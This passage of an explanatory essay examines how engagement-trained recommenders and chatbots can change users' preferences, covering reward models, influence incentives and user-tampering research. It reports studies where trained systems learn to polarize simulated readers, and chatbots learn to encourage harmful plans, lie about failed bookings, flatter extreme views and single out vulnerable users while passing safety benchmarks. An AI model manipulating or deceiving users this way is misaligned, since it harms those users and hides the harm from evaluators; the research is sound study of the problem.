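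Some users report something that sounds like addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, distinguish escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". The last type is hard to tell apart from interest, because a curious person also follows one question to the next. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users responded with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal but notes that it may not amount to a diagnosable condition. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, also reports grief after personality updates, which shows that the companion mattered to people but not whether it was good for them.

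Kirk's trials are decent evidence that a chatbot's personality can make people more attached to it even as it appeals to them less. They don't show that the chatbots made anyone's use compulsive.

### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Some people's interests take up a large part of their lives without doing them any harm. In *Les passions de l'âme* (2003), the psychologist Robert Vallerand and his colleagues define a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person likes, finds important and puts time and energy into. They distinguish harmonious passions, which people take up freely and fit in with the rest of their lives, from obsessive passions, which people feel they have to pursue. People often feel this pressure because their self-esteem or acceptance by others has come to depend on the activity, or because they can't control the excitement. The researchers' questionnaire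 covers whether the activity is in harmony with other things in the person's life and whether the person has difficulty controlling the urge to do it.

People with an obsessive passion for an activity can spend about as much time on it as people with a harmonious passion. In one study, cyclists in Quebec filled in a questionnaire about their passion in summer, and the researchers contacted them again in February, when cycling outdoors there is cold and dangerous. About 30% were still riding. They had scored higher on obsessive passion six months earlier than those who had stopped, but not on harmonious passion.

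Persistence through difficulty can be a sign of a developing interest, as when a child keeps working on a seed experiment they're struggling with. But a person who persists on an icy road may be unable to let the activity go. Being able to stop when there's good reason to is a better sign of interest.

The evidence is mostly correlational and self-reported, and many people score fairly high on both kinds of passion. The distinction is probably better for describing someone's relationship with an activity at a given time than for sorting people into types. It still applies to app design. On Vallerand's account, a feature that ties a person's self-esteem or social standing to using an app every day would encourage obsessive passion.

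### Streaks, badges and rewards that weaken interest

Many apps reward use with badges, points and streaks. A streak counts consecutive days of use and resets to zero after a missed day. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how rewards affect interest.

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett, in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing pictures, surprised others with the same certificate after they drew, and gave a third group nothing. A week or two later, when the pens were back in the classroom and no certificates were offered, the children who had been promised a reward spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised.

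The certificate itself was harmless, since the children who got it as a surprise drew as much as ever. The harm seems to have come from offering it in exchange for drawing. A child who draws to get a certificate may conclude that the certificate is the reason for drawing.

That experiment included only about fifty children, but many others followed, and Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 of them in a 1999 meta-analysis. People who were rewarded simply for doing an interesting task chose to do it less once the rewards stopped, by about 0.40 standard deviations. Unexpected rewards had no reliable effect. Positive feedback about how well people had done made them choose the task more, by 0.33 standard deviations. The researchers argue that a reward weakens interest when people experience it as control and can strengthen it when they experience it as information about their competence.

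Other psychologists disputed how general the harm is. Cameron and colleagues reviewed much the same literature and found that rewards can increase people's interest in tasks they initially find dull. The two findings are compatible, because a reward can't weaken an interest that isn't there yet. A streak might get a beginner through the first tedious weeks of learning a language, and weaken that person's interest a year later.

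A daily streak most resembles the rewards that did the most harm in these experiments, since people know about it in advance and earn it just by turning up. A badge for passing a difficult test is more like feedback. But neither is quite the same as a certificate or a payment, and people also risk losing a streak they have built up, which most of the experiments didn't study. Direct tests of such features have given mixed results. Hanus and Fox (2015) compared two university classes over a term and found that motivation fell more in the one with badges and leaderboards. Mekler and colleagues (2017) asked people to tag images and found that points, levels and leaderboards led them to write more tags without changing their intrinsic motivation.

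If streaks were weakening users' interest in an app, the company would be slow to notice it in its usage statistics. The children's loss of interest in drawing became visible only once the rewards were gone and they were free to do something else. A company that runs streaks permanently never creates those conditions, and it may well see more use while the streak lasts. To find out whether interest has weakened, it would have to turn the streak off for some users and see who still uses the app.

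### When past use changes present enjoyment

George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists shouldn't explain changes in behaviour by changes in taste. They treated past consumption as building up, or running down, a kind of capital. Someone who has listened to a lot of music gets more out of the next hour, so they listen more, although their underlying taste for musical enjoyment is the same. A heroin user's past use reduces the euphoria they get from a given dose, and they may take more to make up for it. Use can rise over time in both cases, so usage data showing a rise doesn't distinguish between them. Becker and Kevin Murphy developed this account of past consumption into a fuller theory of addiction in 1988.

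On this view, Finley's tastes never changed. Finley always enjoyed music to some degree and has become better at enjoying jazz, which fits the idea that interest grows with knowledge. But Finley's preferences, in the broad sense, clearly did change, and calling the change capital doesn't show whether it was good.

Here is an invented illustration of the model, simpler than the economists' own. Let c be how much someone uses an app in a given period, and let S be the stock left by past use, which here is just the amount they used in the period before. Their utility, meaning how well off they are in that period, is:

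utility = c − c²/2 + 0.5Sc + dS

The first two terms represent the enjoyment of use, with each extra bit adding less. The third represents how past use makes present use more rewarding. The last is the effect of past use on the person, regardless of how much they use the app now. If d is positive, past use has improved the rest of their life by leaving them with something like knowledge or friends, whereas a negative d means it has left them with something like poor sleep and neglected friends.

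Now take a user who looks only at the present. They increase their use until a little more would add nothing, which happens at c = 1 + 0.5S. Since d isn't in that formula, it has no effect on what they do. Starting with no past use, they go through the following three periods:

| Period | Stock S | Use c | Utility if d = 0.5 | Utility if d = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.63 | −0.38 |
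| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.28 | −0.72 |

Use rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 whatever d is. One user is better off every period, but the other would have been better off never starting, since never using the app gives a utility of 0. An analyst who saw only the usage column couldn't tell the two users apart, and neither could a system trained on it.

The worse-off user also has a reason to carry on. If they stopped in period 3, their utility would be −2.25, because past use would still lower it and they would lose the enjoyment of present use. If they carried on, it would be −0.72. One period without the app would bring the stock back to zero, but a person who looks only at the present never takes that period off.

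The usage of people who plan ahead does contain information about d, because they consider how today's use will affect tomorrow. Suppose someone plans the first two periods together and cares equally about both. If d = 0.5, they start with about 2.67 units of use, far more than the user who looks only at the present. Their utility in the first period is negative, at −0.89, but they accept this because the second period more than makes up for it. Daniel did something similar when he sat through weeks of concerts he couldn't yet follow. If d = −1.5, the same planner uses nothing in the first period.

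How much real usage tells us therefore depends on how far ahead people look and whether they know d, which newcomers usually don't. Daniel at least had a friend who loved the music and could vouch for where the effort led, but few people who open a video app have any idea what a year of using it will do to them.

### Users who disagree with themselves

People may use a system more than they want to, even when using it has no lasting effect on them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

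Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video, the impulsive self is hooked with probability p, and the user then watches the next one automatically. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the impulsive self isn't hooked, the reflective self decides whether to keep watching. It gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video it still wants more with probability q. For each video watched, the user gives up something else they could be doing, which is worth W.

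A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the videos. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for an average of p/(1 − p) more videos, each of which costs the user W. Adding the parts together gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

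average benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it doesn't if the expected benefit is below zero.

Suppose v = 3 and W = 1, with q = 0.5 and p = 0 at first. The average session is 2 videos long and is worth 4 to the user. The company then changes its recommendations, and the average session doubles to 4 videos. If it doubled because the videos stay worthwhile for longer (q = 0.75), a session is now worth 8. If it doubled because the videos have become more moreish (p = 2/3), a session is worth only 2, although the company sees the same increase in length.

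If the company keeps making the videos more moreish, sessions reach 6 videos at p = 0.8, where the benefit to the user is zero. Beyond that point the user quits the app, so session length drops from its maximum to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company varies only moreishness, maximizing session length always leaves the user with zero benefit. The model also explains why some people spend hours on an app and then delete their account.

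A company can make this mistake without being greedy. In the model, the company wants its users to be happy and takes their behaviour as evidence of what makes them happy. A charity's browser plug-in would make the same mistake if it had only the same data.

Moreish content isn't necessarily bad. Exciting videos may also be more valuable, in which case making them more moreish helps the user up to a point and harms them beyond it. Session length can mislead even when impulse plays no part. Someone who needed one short instructional video may spend longer watching a long series because it takes longer to give them what they came for.

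Session length alone can't separate these cases, because many combinations of p, q, v and W produce the same length, but other behaviour can narrow down the possibilities. If sessions get longer but fewer people open the app on a given day, the app has probably become more moreish and less valuable. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to take over, so if many people leave at the break, they had probably already had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues also propose asking some people questions, such as how long they had meant to stay, and using their answers to work out when the much larger body of behavioural data can be trusted.

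The break, like making people eat popcorn with the other hand, interrupts an automatic routine so that they use their own judgment again. It would do less to identify a compulsion of the kind Robinson and Berridge describe, because such a compulsion affects the judgment itself.

The model has its own bias because it treats only the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones. Most people would accept that in the crisps example, but a plan isn't necessarily wiser than what someone does instead. Someone who planned to spend the evening on their tax return and watched cartoons may have had the better evening.

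### Is use still evidence of value?

Companies and many economists would reply that use is still evidence of value, though imperfect, because people choose to open an app when they could do other things. How people spend their time may also be a more accurate guide to their preferences than surveys, where they might feel obliged to say they prefer documentaries. And data on use cover every user, while only a few people answer surveys.

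Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose p, which measures moreishness, never exceeds 0.05, the average value of every kind of content is within 0.1 of 3, and the session that is best for the user is 4 videos long. Their formula then guarantees that if a company maximizes session length, the user loses less than 1 unit of benefit out of roughly 8. An encyclopedia or a site of chess lessons might well meet those conditions. But a company can't tell from session length whether it meets them, so it would need other evidence before relying on session length as a guide to benefit.

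Return visits are better evidence than long sessions, because in the model the reflective self chooses whether to visit. A visit shows that the user expected it to be worth more than doing something else, but not how much more. The user whose sessions had grown to 6 videos was still coming back, despite getting nothing out of it.

That argument also assumes that the user stays the same, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. If past use changes people, we can infer even less from a return visit. The worse-off user in the Stigler and Becker illustration comes back each period because, counting only that period, returning is better for them than staying away. They are still much worse off than if they had never started. So we can't tell from their visits whether the app has improved their life, which is what matters for telling cultivation from tampering.

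One way to find out whether people benefit from heavy use is to have them stop. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media for a while were no less happy afterwards, and some seemed happier. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hours of use measure benefit. But they don't show that the hours were worthless, since people value things besides happiness, and a few weeks may be too short for them to miss what an app was good for.

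Use is evidence that something keeps a person coming back, and in favourable conditions the reason is mostly the value they get from the product. Use becomes weaker evidence of that value as a company optimizes for it. When nobody is trying to lengthen sessions on a video app, a long session may well mean that the videos were good. A system trained to lengthen sessions will promote whatever lengthens them, and if videos that are merely hard to stop watching are easier to find than good ones, they will account for more and more of the long sessions.

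## How training for engagement rewards changing the user

A system that learns from watch time gets the same reward for changing viewers as for finding videos they already like. If changing viewers is easier than pleasing them as they are, training will tend to make the system change them. The strength of this tendency depends a great deal on how far into the future training counts rewards.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

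*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He goes back to his original preferences only if the system stops.

At each step, the system's reward is Bob's current rating of what it has just done. Before he is converted, Bob rates being shown conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once converted, he rates the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob starts out unconverted, so the system gets −100 the first time it shows him the content and 100 each time after that.

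| Steps that count | Total if the system always pushes | Total if it never pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

The best policy is to leave Bob alone if training counts only one or two steps, but to convert him immediately and keep going if it counts three or more. Each step after the third adds another 90 points to the advantage of converting him. Bob's original objection counts only once, because he no longer objects after the first step.

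The result is similar if training has no final step and uses a discount factor γ, like the one in Pinterest's formula. Always pushing is then worth −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ), and never pushing is worth 10/(1 − γ). Pushing is worth more whenever γ is above 0.55. At γ = 0.9, always pushing is worth 800 and never pushing is worth 100.

Pushing would still give the higher total eventually even if Bob hated conspiracy theories far more than a rating of −100 implies. If his old self rated the first push at −1,000, pushing would give the higher total from 13 steps onwards. A better objection is that the sum treats 100 points from the converted Bob as equal to 100 points from the old one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. Training on clicks makes the comparison anyway, since a click from a converted user counts as much as any other.

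### The dynamic-reward model

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to another, and a single reward function that scores what happens. That leaves no room for Bob, who scores the same event differently before and after his conversion. The dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, makes room for him. It has five parts:

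- S, the possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, written θ, covers whatever affects how they evaluate things, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state θ would give to that step.

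The important addition is that θ appears in T, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Somebody then has to decide which version of the person should do the scoring. A recommender that learns from clicks settles this by default. The click at step 12 comes from the user as they are at step 12, so the system maximizes the expected value of

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H−1(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H)

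where H is the optimization horizon. Carroll and colleagues call this sum the real-time reward. Nobody has to tell the system to change anyone. The way people change is part of how the world responds to its actions, and a good enough learner will pick it up along with everything else that affects the total.

To say that a system influenced somebody, we need to compare what happened with something else. The definition compares it with a policy π₀ that always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the path their cognitive states will take:

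P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for it influences the person. If even one of the best policies left the person alone, training could settle on that policy without losing any reward. Bob's system has an influence incentive with a horizon of three steps but not with a horizon of two. For a real feed, it is much less clear what doing nothing would mean.

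Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates being nudged when she is tired but likes it once she has some energy. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, including the ratings. Yet many people who would object to converting Bob would be glad to see Diana get off the couch, or would at least hesitate to object.

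An influence incentive is therefore not the same as an incentive to tamper. A music teacher whose pay depended on how much pupils enjoyed lessons over a year would also have an influence incentive, and might respond by teaching well. The model can show that an objective rewards changing somebody, but it doesn't include whatever makes Diana's case seem better than Bob's.

### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is safe

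Carroll and colleagues prove that something like Bob's result holds more widely. Their theorem covers cases where the person has two possible cognitive states, θ_old and θ_new, each action has a certain outcome, and the change from old to new is permanent. (Bob can change back, so he falls just outside it.) Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Suppose that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

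r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_old) > ε

Here s₀ is the starting situation, s′ is the situation just after the change, and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never cause the change. By the theorem, if the changed person would be more rewarding on average for ever and the horizon is long enough, every policy that is best for real-time reward will change the person.

This is because the system gives up some reward once, to change the user, and then gains extra reward at every later step. If it gives up C and gains g per step, it makes up the loss after C/g steps, however large C is. For Bob, C is 110 and g is 90, so two later steps are enough. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be in practice. If g is tiny, the required horizon could be longer than any company's training, and even where the best policy changes people, a real system may never find it.

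Short horizons can also lead a system to change users for the worse. In another example, a system can show somebody proper news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward, but it leaves the person disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that optimizes only for the next step's reward shows clickbait anyway. With a longer horizon, the system can account for the lost trust and avoid clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

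A longer horizon can also allow new kinds of influence. If it takes twenty steps to get somebody hooked, a system that optimizes only one step ahead can't learn to do it for the sake of the later reward. Developers who lengthen an app's horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore start rewarding habit-forming designs instead.

Some influence is rewarded only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect wears off. Influence earns more in total only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, so an engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive to influence the person.

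Short horizons also remove the incentive to teach. A recommender rewarded only for the next clip gets no reward for playing Daniel music that he won't enjoy until next month. Kuaishou's scheme rewards each video separately, so its system has as little incentive to help a beginner through the hard part of a subject as it has to plan a conversion like Bob's.

### User tampering

Some researchers look for such incentives by drawing causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for a system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow means that the first thing affects the second. If a path of arrows leads from a decision, through a circle, to a reward, the system may be able to raise its reward by changing whatever that circle stands for.

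Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew one for a news feed. A simple version includes only the system's recommendations, its record of clicks and its rewards. They argue that this leaves something out. Imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. So the diagram needs another circle for what is going on in the user's head, and recommendations affect that too. It then contains this path:

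recommendation → user's later opinions → later clicks → reward

They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward along such a path. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

This comparison can show whether a system acts as it does because of its effect on people, which usage data can't show. But it includes more than the word "tampering" suggests. A recommender that has learned to avoid clickbait because clickbait disillusions people would also behave differently if people never changed, so by this definition it exploits user tampering, even though it treats its users better. The same is true of a system that introduced people to difficult music because they would come to enjoy it.

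The diagram also helps explain why some proposed safeguards don't protect the users of a news feed. Researchers had already studied systems that interfere with their own reward functions, and had suggested ways to stop them. A news feed changes how likely people are to click without changing its reward function, which still gives one point per click.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation to see whether a standard learning method would find this route. The system made 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and got one point per click. Of the five simulated users, the "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others, the "strong right" user was the mirror image, and the other three were more moderate.

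The researchers also wrote a rule for how users change. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles went up by a random factor, to a maximum of 75%, and the same happened in reverse for right-wing users. They based the rule loosely on a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

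To see why the rule matters, suppose that showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If the factor averaged 1.1, doing so would also raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article from 40% to 44%. The system would recover the lost clicks after eight more left-wing articles, so annoying the user would increase total clicks if it happened early enough.

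The trained system did much the same. For roughly the first quarter of a session with a left-wing user, it showed left-wing and centrist articles to identify the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, whom the polarization rule didn't affect, mostly got centrist articles. The researchers ran 10,000 test sessions per user, and the pattern reappeared when they retrained the system and when they tested it on new users.

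Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the manipulative policy with a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The alternative earned about as many clicks. They find this worrying, because training kept producing the manipulative policy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also encouraging, because a company might lose very little by ruling manipulation out. However, about three of the ten random articles would have come from the opposing side, so some of the alternative's clicks probably came from accidental polarization.

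### What "preferences" leaves out

Kasirzadeh and Evans say in a footnote that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Their simulation represents all four as three probabilities of clicking. This is reasonable for predicting what a click-trained system will do, because the system has no richer information about the user either. But it hides much of what matters for judging the result.

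A left-wing user who now clicks on left-wing articles 60% of the time instead of 40% may have changed their mind about tax policy, or become angrier without changing their beliefs. They may have become interested in politics and started reading more of everything, with the increase showing up only in the source the system happens to offer. Or they may have got into the habit of clicking. A click probability doesn't show whether the user's beliefs are true or supported by good evidence, or whether their knowledge has grown, so the simulation can't distinguish somebody who has learned something from somebody who has been made angrier.

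The dynamic-reward model has a similar problem, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the term "cognitive state" because methods for learning what people want also pick up hunger, tiredness, mistakes and passing moods. If a feed leaves somebody too tired to enjoy anything demanding, it has influenced θ, even if their tastes are the same the next morning.

### Incentives that a training method hides

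A system can also raise its score by changing who uses it. A news site that runs inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and keep the extreme ones, whose clicks are easier to predict. Its predictions become more accurate, although no individual reader has changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change an algorithm causes in its own incoming data, which covers both driving people away and changing the tastes of those who stay. An auditor who compared the average user in January with the average user in June could easily confuse the two.

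They also distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough learner to that behaviour, and hidden if it wouldn't. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. Changing its users may greatly improve the score of a recommender that learns only from the next click, but the gains arrive too late to affect its training, so the incentive stays hidden.

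Krueger and colleagues found that a small change in training can reveal an incentive for a program to make its own future predictions easier. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess was zero each time. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable from then on, and so easier to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't learn this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now learned the trick, even though the scoring rule was the same. Each copy still learned only from its immediate errors, but the selection between copies favoured those that had made their later predictions easier.

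The same thing happened in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the mix of users changed more for a given level of accuracy. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving each program between separate groups of users, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

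Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed for a few weeks and keep the one that brings the most people back. If one version happens to make people more dependent on the app, that version will have an advantage in the test, even if each version learned only from the next click. The company can therefore select for longer-term effects on users than its algorithm was trained on. Pinterest's method has a similar effect because its engineers chose to reward same-day behaviour that predicted later visits.

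Krueger and colleagues add that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. They often prefer the former, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. A system rewarded for keeping Finley's preferences fixed would have an incentive to keep Finley away from jazz.

### Incentive, intention and effect

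These incentives can exist without anybody intending to change users. The engineers in Bob's case could be horrified by what their system learned. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis, studies the opposite case, where the designer deliberately rewards a simulated recommender for moving users' political beliefs. Sparr doesn't claim that anybody is doing this. If a company did, an investigator could look for the instruction in its code or emails, but would find no such instruction in a case like Bob's, because the system's only instruction is to maximize clicks.

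A system can have an incentive to change its users without having any effect on them. It may be too weak to find the policy that exploits the incentive, or people may be harder to change than they are in the model. A system can also affect people without any incentive to do so. A feed that shows posts at random might introduce Finley to jazz, even though nothing in its design favours jazz over cooking.

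Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. If a system is rewarded only for being unpredictable, its best policy is to choose content at random. If random content changes people, the objective counts as creating an influence incentive, even though the changes earn no reward. The definition is deliberately broad because accidental changes can also do harm. But accidental changes aren't preference tampering, because training doesn't select them for the reward they bring. To establish tampering, an investigator would need something closer to the comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose, between the actual system and one trained in a setting where changing people brought no benefit.

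### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training a chatbot on its users' reactions could lead to. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its makers had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs up, let it talk to the users again, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. They did this in four settings:

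| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Hearing that a booking had worked, when in fact the software had failed | Lie about the booking, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having gone ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them went ahead |
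| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and got worse as training continued. The same happened with larger models from another family, Gemma 2.

Only some of this involves changing what people want. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot learned to approve of what users already wanted or believed. In the advice setting, which is closest to Bob's case, the chatbot had to get an undecided person to do something, and then got better ratings because the person had enjoyed it. The researchers concede that this setting is unrealistic. In the booking setting, the chatbot sometimes learned to discourage people from taking a trip they wanted to take, which spared it from admitting a failure. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

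Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. So the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users, in which only some, the vulnerable ones, rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest preferred sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. In the main version, the details suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. But the result was similar without those hints, as long as something still distinguished these users from the rest.

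The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this didn't help much. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and more often steered people away from making them, which the filtering model was worse at spotting.

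Standard tests mostly missed the problem. On published benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the manipulative chatbots often scored about the same as the original model. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests. Those that had received extra safety examples sometimes scored better than the original while still encouraging users' harmful plans. Benchmark questions don't vary by user, so they are unlikely to include the details that trigger bad behaviour towards a few. The researchers had more success using a language model to check conversations like those in training, but mainly where the harm was obvious.

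When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They point out that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers, so it is weak evidence for or against anything like an intention to manipulate.

### How much can simulations show?

The results of all these experiments depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people behave. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarize people, and their system learned to polarize them. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment gave bad advice after the simulated users were told to reward it. Neither result is an estimate of how often real systems manipulate people.

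The simulations test whether the system's behaviour follows from those assumptions, which wasn't guaranteed. The polarizing recommender had to learn on its own that showing people articles they disliked would increase engagement later. The chatbot had to overcome its safety training and learn which 2% of users to treat differently. These results make it hard to argue that ordinary training would miss an opportunity to increase engagement by changing users, if one existed. Whether one exists depends on how real people change, which a simulation can't establish.

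Williams and colleagues argue, plausibly, that their results need only a small minority of real users to give feedback of this kind. But their simulated users gave it consistently. Real feedback is sparser and noisier, which would make a small group harder to find, though a real company's years of data about each person would make it easier. The simulated conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training over as many as ten exchanges was too unstable to add much harm. That was a limit of their method in 2024, so it is still unclear what better methods would do over longer conversations.

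Since then, training on real users' reactions has confirmed part of this account. In 2025, OpenAI's flattering update and a Meta chatbot that sought heart reactions showed that systems learn to win real people's approval in ways their makers didn't plan. Neither case showed that users' wants had changed, or that the training optimized far enough ahead to reward such a change.

Kirk's trials supply a different part of the evidence. In them, a relationship-seeking chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, but the researchers had set the chatbot's personality themselves, so no training process had selected it for that effect. Connecting the two parts would require training a system on real people's engagement over weeks, then checking whether it changed what they wanted more than an otherwise identical system that learned only from the next response.

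## What experiments with real users show about changing tastes

To learn how a system changes real people, researchers have to alter it and watch what happens. The largest such experiments concern political opinions rather than tastes and interests, but they are the best evidence on whether an ordinary feed changes its users at all.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let people choose between a feed arranged by its algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run two experiments at once, without X's involvement. They paid 4,965 active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the study, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, which was the default,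 so the researchers could study the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

Turning on the algorithmic feed led people to use X more and moved their opinions to the right. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Party allegiance, dislike of the other party and life satisfaction didn't measurably change. This fits Kanwal and Tran's description of preferences as layered, with passing wants alongside identities and values that last much longer.

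The algorithm showed people somewhat more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organizations. The posts it picked had nearly five times as many likes on average. The experiment shows that X's feed influenced people, compared with a chronological feed. It doesn't show preference tampering, because a system that favoured popular posts might produce the same shift in opinion even if the shift didn't further its objective.

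Turning the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm's influence lasts. Of the people who turned it on, 12% ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8% of those who didn't. The researchers also checked what each person would see on the chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had turned the algorithm on, so they would have kept seeing those posts if they had switched back.

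This explains how an effect could last, but nobody in the study turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The people whose opinions moved had chosen the chronological feed before the study began. They were older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the researchers acknowledge the two groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The algorithm may have little effect on the opinions of most people who use it by default.

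### Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues recount that these users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a related experiment in which showing people less content from like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

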